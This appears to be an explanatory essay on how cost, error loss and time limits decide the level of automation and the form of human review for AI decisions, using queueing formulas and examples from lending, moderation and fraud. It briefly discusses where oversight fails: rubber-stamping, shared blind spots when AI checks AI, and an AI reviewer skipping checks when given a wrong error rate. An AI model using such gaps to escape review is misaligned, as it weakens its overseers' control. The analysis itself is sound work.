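# Choosing the level of automation: how cost and time limits decide where humans review AI decisions

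## Levels of automation and forms of human review

Organisations that use software to make decisions have to choose a level of automation, meaning how much of a decision the software makes and carries out without a person. They can have people check every decision, some of them or none. A bank may let a model approve small loans and leave the large ones to its staff. A social network may let software delete a post and involve a person only if the author complains.

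Online video moderation is near the fully automated extreme. TikTok's users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, or about 464 million a day, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). TikTok removed about 188.3 million of them, 97.4% through automated systems. Leaving a video up is also a decision, so the platform makes about 464 million decisions a day, of which about two million are removals. If people looked at every new video for only ten seconds, the work would take nearly 1.3 million hours a day, or about 160,000 people on eight-hour shifts without a break.

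At the other extreme, a hypothetical plant makes 300 turbine blades a day, each worth $2,000. A camera system judges every blade, and an inspector then spends ten minutes on each one. Seven inspectors can cover the resulting 50 hours of work a day. At $45 an hour, the inspection adds $7.50 to the cost of a $2,000 blade.

Volume clearly explains part of the difference, but a factory that stamps out millions of washers has high volume too, and a platform can still afford to have people review the few thousand posts where a mistake would do the most damage. The cost of a check, the damage from an error, the time available and the reliability of the person checking also matter. Trades are easier to compare on these points if we describe separately how much the machine does and what the person does.

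### Scales of automation

Engineers were ranking degrees of automation decades before the current generation of AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. An operator could steer such an arm movement by movement, or could give a computer a goal and supervise while it did the work. Many arrangements lie between those two, and Sheridan and Verplank put them on a scale of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale. In outline it runs like this:

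| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
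| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects the case for reporting |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person |

Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation, so a single number for the whole system would hide the differences between them. For example, a lender's software might collect an applicant's bank records and calculate the risk of default without human help, while a loan officer makes the decision and a payment system sends the money.

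The 2000 model also includes criteria for choosing a level. The designer first considers how the automation will affect its users' workload, their grasp of the situation, their skills, and their tendency to trust the machine too much. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Serious consequences are a reason to keep a person in the decision, unless events move too fast for a person to respond. The model gives much less guidance on the cost of the person's attention, perhaps because a cockpit or a control room has an operator on duty anyway. That cost matters to an organisation that must hire thousands of reviewers, and economists have recently begun to study it. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, compare no automation, full automation and partial automation (the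 machine does part of a task and people do the rest) to find the cheapest option.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale has an outsized effect on the cost of review. At level 5 the system acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approval to a gate and the veto to a switch. They argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between the two levels, although the scale presents the step as one more increment. If the reviewer is off sick, a level 5 system stops and a queue builds up, while a level 6 system carries on and its errors take effect. An organisation at level 5 therefore has to pay for approvals in proportion to its volume. At level 6 it can reduce the attention reviewers give to decisions, and the effects may go unnoticed for some time.

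Newer scales still use graded levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from the undersea scale through the 2000 model to SAE J3016, the standard levels of driving automation, and then applies graded levels to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Its five levels come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) and are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent asks an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition that calls for approval. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

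The level of automation determines how much authority the machine has, but not how many of its decisions a person reviews. A system at level 7 acts and then reports what it did. A clerk might read all of these reports, one in a hundred, or none.

### Five forms of review

A loan application shows how the main forms of human review differ. Suppose a self-employed electrician asks to borrow $10,000. The lender's model calculates a high risk of default because the electrician's income is uneven, so it recommends refusal. This is a mistake, since anyone who read two years of bank statements would see that the income easily covers the repayments.

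Under per-decision review, a person checks every machine decision before it takes effect. For example, a loan officer who reads an electrician's file can overrule the model's refusal and grant the loan. But the officer must also review every other file, and if the model is good, most of that work is spent on decisions it got right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest kind of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. The officer may therefore be less likely to catch a wrong refusal in the fiftieth file of the day than in the fifth.

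The lender can save much of that labour with selective review, in which a person checks only the cases that a rule or a confidence score picks out. Suppose the officer sees every application above $25,000 and every one where the model's confidence score is below 90%. The electrician wants $10,000 and the model's score is 94%, so the mistaken refusal goes out without review. Selection by confidence works to the extent that the model's wrong decisions have low scores.

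In after-the-fact review, the machine's decision takes effect at once, and a person may later check and reverse it. Suppose a lender's system refuses an electrician a loan within seconds. The electrician complains, and a week later an officer reads the file and grants the loan. If the electrician goes to another lender instead, the first one never learns of its mistake. Wrongly approving a loan is harder to repair, because once the lender has paid $10,000 to a fraudster, changing the decision does not bring the money back.

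Online platforms correct mistakes this way on a large scale. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million content moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. The 30% is not the platforms' error rate, because people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal, and many people with a good case never appeal.

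To learn its error rate, an organisation needs audit sampling, in which a person checks a random sample of decisions. If the lender makes 10,000 decisions a month and an officer rechecks 200, the electrician's file has a 2% chance of being in the sample. The audit is therefore almost useless as a remedy for the electrician, but it is still useful to the lender. If the officer finds 12 wrong decisions among the 200, the model is probably wrong in about 6% of cases, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 10%. A random sample also includes cases like the electrician's, where the model was confident and the selection rule did not pick the file for review. The lender may respond to the results by retraining the model or sending more files to its officers.

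People can also set limits on what the machine may do before any application arrives. The lender's credit committee might let the model approve loans of up to $15,000 and forbid it to refuse anyone for uneven income alone. The software must then ask the electrician for tax returns or pass the file to an officer. The committee can protect the electrician this way without seeing the application, but only if it foresees the problem. Baum and Laux call this mode anticipatory and illustrate it with emergency braking in a car. Nobody can step in during the braking, but a person can adjust the sensitivity or the trigger distance beforehand and revise the settings after seeing how the car behaves.

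Baum and Laux sort the other forms by whether a person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long the delay. A lender that holds the day's refusals overnight so that an officer can go through them in the morning is still checking them in advance. Appeals fit this scheme less well. In what Baum and Laux call asynchronous oversight, a person reviews past decisions to improve future ones. This describes an audit, but a successful appeal corrects the individual decision after it has taken effect, often soon enough to help. Any estimate of costs should include the value of that correction, which is a good reason to keep after-the-fact review separate from audit sampling.

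### Time, cost and error

The choice among these forms turns on a few quantities, and the same lender can illustrate them.

The decision window is the time between when a case arrives and when a decision must take effect. If the lender promises an answer within two days, the window is two days. For a car that has to brake, it is a fraction of a second. Latency is the time a machine or a person takes to return a decision, including any wait in a queue. The officer may need only 20 minutes for the electrician's file, but if the file waits six hours in the queue, the latency is six hours and 20 minutes. A person can check a decision before it takes effect only if the latency is no longer than the window.

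Review cost is the labour and overhead spent on one human check. A twenty-minute check at $45 an hour, including overhead, costs $15. Error loss is the harm or expense caused by one wrong decision that nobody corrects, and it depends on the type of error. The lender might forgo $1,200 in interest if it refuses the electrician, but it could lose the whole $10,000 if it lends to someone who never repays. The refused electrician also loses something, perhaps a contract that needed new equipment, but the lender's accounts don't include that loss. A check is worth paying for when it costs less than the errors it prevents, so choosing to count the electrician's loss can change whether a check is worthwhile.

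Reviewers miss some wrong machine decisions, and the share they notice and correct is called the catch rate. An officer who sees 50 wrong recommendations and corrects 35 has a catch rate of 70%. For each of the other 15, the lender bears both the review cost and the error loss.

A false alarm is a sound item or legitimate action that the machine flags as bad. The electrician's application is one example. Most of the roughly 6.3 million videos that TikTok reinstated after appeals in the second quarter of 2026 were presumably false alarms too. Reinstatements equaled about 3.3% of removals that quarter. The true number of false alarms is probably higher, since appealing takes effort. Appeals also reveal almost nothing about the opposite mistake, leaving a harmful video up, because the uploader has no reason to complain.

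### Why "human in the loop" is too vague

People often describe any of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes several origins of the phrase. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplies feedback or labels that developers use for further training. Baum and Laux point out that the term covers both an annotator who labels the examples a learning system is least certain about and a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. It is possible that neither person ever changes a live decision, and the annotator may never see one.

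A common refinement places people in, on or over the loop. In the version from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. This is better, but still coarse for estimating costs, because "on the loop" could mean selective review or a veto at level 6, and "over the loop" covers both limits set in advance and audits.

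The term "human in the loop" is most misleading in comparisons between sectors, because it can cover very different amounts of review. A bank whose officers sign off every loan and a platform whose staff hear appeals could both claim to have humans in the loop. But the bank's review work grows with the number of applications, while the platform's appeals work grows with the number of complaints. TikTok made around 104 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2026, and Social Media Today reports that 94.1% of them were automated, without human review.

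The phrase "in the loop" also doesn't indicate how good the check is, which is awkward for laws that require a person's involvement. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking is in the loop by any definition, and Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared monitor outside it may give better protection. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. To reduce harm in this way, overseers must understand enough to see when action is needed and have enough control to take it.

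Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight among several people, who do different kinds of work. In their hospital examples, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. A system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance over many cases and eventually retrains it. A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. If the radiologist reads every report, each scan adds to the radiologist's work, while the designer and the compliance officer can cover a thousand more scans with little extra effort.

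## When a human check costs less than the errors it prevents

To derive the break-even rule for a human check, work out the average cost of one decision without a check, and then with one.

Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong, and L the error loss. Without a check, the average loss is p × L. A reviewer with catch rate r corrects that share of the wrong decisions, which saves p × r × L. Against this saving stand the review cost c and the cost of delay d, if waiting for a person holds up something valuable. The reviewer also overturns some decisions that were right. If this happens to a share f of the correct decisions and costs M each time, it adds (1 − p) × f × M. So the check pays when

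p × r × L > c + d + (1 − p) × f × M

The last term is easy to forget, but it can be large because correct decisions usually far outnumber wrong ones. With a 2% error rate, a reviewer has 49 chances to overturn a correct decision for every chance to fix a wrong one.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a compact version of the rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. It combines the reviewer's misses and wrong corrections into one figure, the chance that an item is still wrong after review. Review is cheaper than accepting the software's reading unchecked if the software's chance of being right is below 1 minus that figure minus c/L. Suppose a check costs $1 (c), a wrong amount costs $50 (L), and 1% of amounts are still wrong after review. Review is then worth its cost for any amount that the software has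 less than a 97% chance of reading correctly. If a wrong amount costs only $1, no check is worthwhile, however inaccurate the software is.

False alarms and misses often have very different costs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. In its illustrative example, a review costs 1 unit, a false alarm 3 and a missed warm day 100. With a perfect reviewer, a "safe" prediction is worth checking when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a "warm" prediction when that chance exceeds 33%. If the reviewer is right only 90% of the time, the threshold for "safe" predictions rises to about 1.4%, and no "warm" prediction is worth checking because the reviewer would too often turn a correct warning into a miss.

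Human review also has to beat the best automatic system available, which may be better than the one in use. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) starts with a classifier already tuned to the costs of its errors, then calculates how low the cost of review must be for sending uncertain cases to people to reduce the total cost further. In the salmon test, this kind of tuning brought the cost to 0.596 units a day with no review. Two rules of thumb that sent 55% and 75% of days to a reviewer cost more, at 0.814 and 1.244 units a day. The cheapest policy sent 31% of days to a reviewer and cost 0.416.

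### A post and a machined part

Suppose an AI is wrong about 2% of social media posts, a reviewer catches 80% of its errors, and each error costs the platform $0.50. Checking a post saves an average of 0.02 × 0.80 × $0.50, or $0.008. If the check takes 30 seconds and the reviewer earns $18 an hour, it costs $0.15, nearly 19 times what it saves.

Suppose a wrong decision about a machined part costs $400, with the same error rate and catch rate. The check now saves $6.40, and one minute of an inspector's time at $30 an hour costs $0.50. The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, to change whether the check is worth its cost. It leaves out delay and wrongly overturned decisions.

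| Input | Post: assumed | A check starts to pay | Part: assumed | A check stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | above 37.5% | 2% | below 0.16% |
| Catch rate | 80% | never | 80% | below 6.25% |
| Error loss | $0.50 | above $9.38 | $400 | below $31.25 |
| Time per check | 30 seconds | under 1.6 seconds | 1 minute | over 12.8 minutes |

Better reviewers wouldn't make the check on the post worth its cost, since even a perfect one would save only a cent. The realistic option is to check only posts that the machine is more likely to get wrong or where a mistake would cost more. If the machine has a 40% chance of being wrong about a post, a check saves $0.16, which just covers its cost. A check is also worth its cost at the ordinary 2% error rate if a mistake would cost $10.

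Inspecting the part would be worth the money even if the inspector missed nine bad parts in ten. Wrong rejections matter more. The check yields a net saving of $5.90 per part, and if scrapping a sound part costs $120, an inspector who scraps about one sound part in 20 wipes out that saving.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming set out an early form of this comparison for manufacturers in *Out of the Crisis*, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it with his examples. A manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one incoming part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. It then inspects every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and none if it is below.

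In one example, a television maker tests integrated circuits at $0.30 each. A bad circuit costs $30 to repair once it is inside a set, so testing every circuit saves money only if more than 1% are bad. Only 0.015% are bad, so the company wastes almost $0.30 per circuit by testing them all, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In the other example, a department store can check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake costs $500 to correct later. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.05%. The actual rate is 0.1%, so the store should check every transaction.

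Deming's ratio is the break-even rule with a catch rate of 100%, no cost of delay and no sound parts rejected. It assumes that the manufacturer is checking one kind of part, has replacements available, and tests the finished product, which fails if the part is bad and passes if it is good. It also assumes that the supplier's process is in statistical control, meaning that the defect rate varies only randomly around a steady average. A company that doesn't inspect parts to remove bad ones must still inspect enough of them to know that the process remains in control.

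The answer is all or none because the average is steady. If nothing distinguishes one part from the next, a check that saves money on one part saves money on every part, and checking half of them saves only half as much. A confidence score makes it possible to treat cases differently, because it shows which ones are more likely to be wrong.

Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems, examined several manufacturing cases and found that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. But in several cases the process didn't improve enough over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

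AI reviewers can behave in the same all-or-none way. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model check business briefs that another had drafted, each with nine figures. Under the instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error lost 600, so a full check took 27 minutes and saved time on average only when the error rate was above 4.5%. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it looked up either none or all nine of the figures in 96% of reviews. At a 2% error rate it usually checked nothing, and from 10% upwards it checked everything.

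Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when 30% actually were. The reviewer skipped most of its checks, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment involved a single AI model and is weak evidence about people, but a human manager who applies the rule with an outdated error rate would make the same mistake. Lijo calculates that it takes about 67 consecutive error-free audits to show that the error rate is below 4.5%.

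### Automation against full review in fraud operations

Fraud teams face a version of this choice with three options: the software can approve a transaction, block it or send it to an analyst. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, compares a mix of the three with having analysts review everything. The gain from automation is

ΔU = c(N − H) − ηV_FA + (1 − η)V_FB − γV_LB

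N is the number of transactions and H the number of human reviews, so the first term is the labour saved. Analysts catch a share η of fraud. V_FA is the value of fraud that the software approves, of which analysts would have stopped a share η. V_FB is the value of fraud that the software blocks, including the share 1 − η that analysts would have missed. V_LB is the value of legitimate transactions that the software blocks, and γ is the fraction of that value lost to the inconvenience.

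Suppose a team has 1,000 transactions, each review costs $3, and automation leaves 250 for people, saving $2,250 in labour. The software approves $2,000 of fraud, of which analysts would have caught 80%, so the team loses $1,600. The software also blocks $500 of fraud, which gains $100 because analysts would have missed a fifth of it. It blocks $1,000 of honest business at a friction of 10%, which costs $100. Automation saves $650 overall, and would break even if a review cost about $2.13. The equation is slightly biased towards full review because it assumes that analysts never block an honest customer and that waiting for them costs nothing.

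Deng ran the framework on public datasets of e-commerce payments (IEEE-CIS), two days of European card transactions (ULB-Worldline), and Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++). Deng trained a fraud model on earlier transactions and tested the policy on later ones.

| Dataset | Test transactions | Fraudulent | Automated | Reviewed by people | Break-even review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 334,125 | 12,249 | 84.4% | 24.1% | 0.0150 |
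| ULB-Worldline | 140,021 | 211 | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.000172 |
| Elliptic++ | 13,123 | 828 | 81.3% | 43.1% | 0.00670 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the automated decisions. Automation is better when a review costs more than the break-even figure. Deng capped the largest transactions, put values on a logarithmic scale and divided them by the average, so the figures aren't in dollars, and Deng warns against reading them as market prices.

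ULB-Worldline had by far the lowest break-even cost because only about 0.014% of the payments the software approved were fraudulent. The share was higher on Elliptic++ (1.9%) than on IEEE-CIS (1.4%), but the break-even cost on Elliptic++ was less than half as high because the frauds the software approved were small relative to the other transactions. A team that counted errors without considering their value would therefore rank these two datasets in the wrong order.

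The automation rates in the table assume that fraud risk stays at the level past audits found. When Deng allowed for the risk to change each day by 2.5% of the maximum permitted risk, the automated share on IEEE-CIS fell from 84.4% to 5.4%. Deng simulated the audits and had no record of real analysts' decisions, so the study doesn't show what a working fraud team would save.

### Rare errors and repeated errors

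The rule is hard to apply to rare catastrophes because nobody can measure the error rate precisely enough. Suppose a wrong decision would cost $50 million, a check costs $0.50 and the catch rate is 80%. The check saves $4 on average if the machine errs once in 10 million decisions, but only $0.40, less than it costs, if the machine errs once in 100 million. An error-free record can't settle which rate is correct. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. By the same formula, one in 10 million would take about 30 million cases.

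The rule also assumes that errors occur independently. A plant might make 1,000 of the $400 parts a day with a 2% defect rate. If about 20 bad parts turn up at random each day, the inspector has to check every part, which costs $500 a day. If instead the machine slips out of adjustment one day in 50 and spoils every part until someone notices, the average defect rate is the same, but an inspector who checks the first three parts each morning will find the fault 99% of the time, for $1.50 a day. Checking a small sample is then better than either of Deming's options, because one bad part is a sign that the rest are bad too.

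Automated errors often repeat, as they did in 2012 when the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) apply to this case a model that splits expected loss into three factors: the chance of a failure, the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of the harm. They estimate that a five-minute halt trigger and human approval of unusual orders would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, though this figure is only illustrative because it assumes a 15% chance of harm. If the losses built up evenly, someone who stopped the system after five minutes would have saved about $390 million without reviewing any orders.

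A reviewer can also tend to miss the same errors the machine makes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when firms use AI to check AI, the measured cost of checking falls, but both systems may be prone to the same errors. A catch rate measured on ordinary errors would then overstate how often the reviewer catches the errors that matter most.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

Whether the lender's $15 check is worth making depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose 1% of refusals are wrong, officers catch 80% of those, and each wrong refusal costs the lender $1,200 in lost interest. The check then saves the lender $9.60 on average, which is less than it costs. But if a wrongly refused electrician also loses a contract worth $3,000, the check prevents another $24 of loss on average. The total of $33.60 is more than double the cost of the check, but the lender still has no financial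 reason to make it.

Liability can close this gap. The lender would start checking if it had to bear at least $675 of the electrician's loss, a little under a quarter. A fine, a legal duty to compensate, or an insurer that charges more for unchecked refusals could have that effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* models a firm that has people verify a task only if the cost fits its verification budget, which liability and insurance rules help set. Verification also costs more when the outcome takes longer to appear. Slow harms to outsiders are therefore especially likely to escape review, because they are expensive to detect and the firm has little reason to pay.

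Counting costs to outsiders doesn't always favour a human check. If review makes every applicant wait another day but the lender loses no business, that delay is missing from the lender's accounts too. A regulator that counts the electrician's lost contract should also count the cost of the applicants' wait.

### Where expected cost is the wrong measure

Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of Deming's ratio but notes that the cost of accepting a defective part is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to express as a number. The harm from wrongly deleting a political post or missing a suicide threat is also hard to quantify.

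Often it's enough to calculate how much an error would have to cost for the check to be worthwhile. For the post, that amount was $9.38. A missed suicide threat is clearly worse than a $9.38 loss, so the check is worthwhile even without a dollar estimate of the harm.

Lijo applies this approach to AI assistance, using an experiment in which consultants worked on a task that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, handled badly. Consultants who had the model and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 for those without the model, but the share of correct answers fell from 84.5% to 60.0%. Using the model therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept this trade-off.

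A more basic objection is that expected cost is the wrong measure for some harms, even if the prices are right. Skipping a $0.15 check on 464 million videos a day, TikTok's volume, would save about $70 million daily. That saving could outweigh almost any price put on a few missed threats to someone's life, and the people under threat would get none of it. Expected cost also works much better for a firm with many small, independent losses than for one facing a loss that could ruin it. Knight Capital's losses, for example, nearly exhausted its capital, and another company later acquired it.

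Lonkar proves that, whatever the weights, one system can have a better average score than another and still be worse on the dimension that matters most. For example, a document reader could get every name and date right but record payments as receipts.

The usual reply is to set hard limits first, then compare expected costs only among the arrangements that meet them. Lonkar lets software act alone only if the upper confidence bound on each critical type of error is below a maximum the organisation set in advance. Deng limits fraud among automatically approved transactions to 2% for two of the datasets and 0.1% for ULB-Worldline. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes capping total unverified risk, so a firm that halves the unverified share of its AI's work can have the AI do twice as much.

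I think this reply succeeds, but it has a price.

 

A limit on the error rate has to apply to the machine and its reviewers together. If the machine errs in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 0.4% of decisions are still wrong, which exceeds a limit of 0.1%. A second reviewer would lower that to 0.08%, provided the two don't tend to miss the same cases. For the post, the two checks would cost $0.30 and prevent less than a cent of loss. An organisation that sets such a limit has decided that preventing the harm is worth the extra cost.

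## Time limits, queues and the number of reviewers

The break-even rule includes delay as a cost, d, but delay can also rule out a check. Whether an organisation can do anything about this depends on how the decision window compares with the time the check takes and the time spent in the queue before it.

### Three lengths of window

Some decisions must take effect faster than a person can react. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues had 1,469 adults press a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The participants took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for equipment delays, and the task required no judgement. Recognising a situation takes longer. According to *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is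 in checkmate. Some steps in card payments, trading and driving must take effect within 100 milliseconds, so a person cannot review them first, whatever the budget.

For most tasks the practical minimum is much higher, because the reviewer has to read something. A one-minute check doesn't fit into a 20-second window, although a clearer display or a simpler question might shorten the check.

Other windows are long enough for a check, but not for a wait in the queue as well. For example, a reviewer who needs one minute per check can meet a two-minute limit if they start at once, but not if three cases are already waiting. In these cases, paying for more reviewers helps because it shortens the queue.

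If the time limit is long, only the labour cost matters. The lender that promises an answer within two days loses nothing when a file waits six hours for a 20-minute check. Officers can clear Monday's backlog on Tuesday, so the lender needs only enough officers to keep up with the average number of applications, and they are rarely idle.

### How the wait depends on utilisation

Little's law links the length of a queue to the time spent in it. The average number of cases waiting, Q, equals the arrival rate λ multiplied by the average wait W:

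Q = λ × W

If 540 cases arrive an hour and each waits 40 seconds, six are waiting on average. The law holds for almost any queue that is stable over the long run, so a manager can work out the average wait just by counting the cases in the queue. It doesn't predict how long the queue will be, which depends mainly on utilisation, the share of reviewers' available time taken up by arriving cases. With n reviewers who each finish μ cases an hour, utilisation is

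ρ = λ / (nμ)

When incoming work reaches 100% or more of reviewers' capacity, the backlog grows without limit. Below 100%, queues still form because cases arrive irregularly. Five may arrive within a few seconds and none in the next half minute, and reviewers can't use that idle time to work on cases that haven't arrived yet.

The Erlang C formula gives the chance P that a new case finds every reviewer busy. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, set it out together with the average wait. Writing a for the workload λ/μ, which is the average number of busy reviewers, the two formulas are

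P = (aⁿ/n!) / [(1 − ρ)(1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!) + aⁿ/n!]

W = P / (nμ − λ)

The average wait is the chance that all reviewers are busy, divided by the team's spare capacity. The formulas assume that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and wait in one queue, and that most checks are short while a few are long.

Suppose ten reviewers each take an average of one minute a case, so together they can handle 600 cases an hour. At 540 cases an hour, P, the chance that a case has to wait, is 67%. The spare capacity is 60 cases an hour, which gives an average wait of about 40 seconds. At 594 cases an hour, P is 96% and the spare capacity is only six cases an hour, so the average wait is nearly 10 minutes.

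| Cases an hour | Utilisation | Share of cases that wait | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 80% | 41% | 12 seconds | 1.6 |
| 540 | 90% | 67% | 40 seconds | 6 |
| 570 | 95% | 83% | 1 minute 39 seconds | 16 |
| 594 | 99% | 96% | 9 minutes 38 seconds | 95 |

If each reviewer costs $30 an hour, raising utilisation from 90% to 99% lowers the labour cost of a check from about 56 cents to 51 cents but makes the average wait 14 times as long. That could easily be a bad trade. The check on the $400 machined part, for example, saved $6.40 and cost $0.50. If a waiting part costs the plant $1 a minute, the average wait costs 67 cents at 90% utilisation and more than $6.40 at 99%.

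The 10 minutes is a long-run average that the queue would reach only after days of continuous work. A team that starts every morning with an empty queue would average less. Even so, the example shows how sensitive a busy team is to small changes in the rule that selects cases for review. If software handles 5,400 cases an hour, raising the share it refers from 10% to 11% increases the ten reviewers' load from 540 cases an hour to 594.

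In *SARC*, a design for controlling AI agents, Besanson (2026) concludes that an organisation must set its referral rule and staffing together. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and Besanson argues that whether a person is really in the loop can be measured from the review queue.

### Idle staff, bursts and night cover

With ten reviewers and 540 cases an hour, the average wait is 40 seconds, but about a quarter of cases wait more than a minute, too long to fit a one-minute check into a two-minute window. To start at least 99% of cases within a minute, the organisation needs 13 reviewers, who are busy only 69% of the time. To start 99% within ten seconds, it needs 16, who are busy 56% of the time. The labour cost per case rises from 56 cents with ten reviewers to 72 cents with 13 and 89 cents with 16. Each check still takes one minute, so the increase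 comes from paying reviewers for more idle time, which makes it more likely that one is free when a case arrives.

Bursts make this worse. Suppose the ten reviewers normally get 540 cases an hour, but for 20 minutes cases arrive at a rate of 900 an hour. The team falls behind by about 100 cases, and a case at the back of the queue then waits ten minutes. When arrivals return to normal, the backlog shrinks by only one case a minute, so it takes another hour and 40 minutes to clear. A team of 13 would fall behind by about 40 cases and clear them in ten minutes.

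Variation in the length of checks also lengthens the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat a team as a single server and use a standard formula:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average time per case

Here v is the variance of the time per case divided by the square of its average. It is 1 under the Erlang C assumptions. If every case took equally long, v would be 0 and the wait would be half as long. For bursty arrivals, Bartolucci and Vivo adjust the middle term.

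They use the formula to show that AI can save labour and still lengthen the queue. In their example, a person takes an hour to do a task by hand, with little variation. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing a draft, but misses an error in 15% of drafts, and each of those takes about two hours and 20 minutes on average to fix later. Average human time per task falls to 51 minutes, while v rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the manual team is close to its limit and the saving in labour matters more, so the wait is nearly five hours without AI and about three with it. The example is hypothetical, but a team could test it against its own records by logging all the time each case takes, including later repairs.

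Night cover adds a cost that has little to do with the number of cases. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled at all times takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays, sickness and training. A 2006 calculation for the Virginia Department of Corrections put the number at 5.13 full-time staff for a prison security post. A reviewer's post may need somewhat fewer or more. If a reviewer paid $30 an hour gets 12 cases in an eight-hour night shift, each check costs $20, even though it takes only a minute of work, or 50 cents of the reviewer's pay.

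### Large teams wait less

Larger teams can run closer to full capacity without long waits. At 90% utilisation and one minute a case, a single reviewer's cases wait nine minutes on average. With ten reviewers sharing one queue, the average wait is 40 seconds, and with 100 it is about 1.3 seconds. In a large team somebody is nearly always about to finish, and with a shared queue no case waits while a reviewer is idle.

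Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain a rule of thumb for staffing, in which the spare capacity grows with the square root of the workload:

n = a + β√a

The organisation picks β according to how much waiting it can accept. With β = 1, roughly a fifth of cases in a large team have to wait. A workload that would keep nine people busy then needs 12 reviewers, a margin of a third. One that would keep 100 people busy needs 110, and one that would keep 10,000 busy needs 10,100, a margin of 1%. A big platform can therefore promise a fast response with a much smaller share of idle time than a small firm.

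The advantage disappears if the reviewers can't take each other's cases. A hundred reviewers split evenly among ten languages work as ten teams of ten, and at 90% utilisation their cases wait 40 seconds instead of 1.3 seconds. Pooling also does little against a burst that affects all the work at once, such as a software fault that sends every case to a person.

The staffing rule treats the length of a check as fixed, but reviewers partly choose it. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models physicians who either confirm an AI's suggestion quickly or make their own diagnosis, depending on the incentives in their contract. In a busy team, a small change in behaviour can overload the queue. If the ten reviewers with 540 cases an hour took more care and spent 70 seconds on each case instead of 60, utilisation would rise from 90% to 105%, and the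 queue would never clear.

### When there are more cases than people can check

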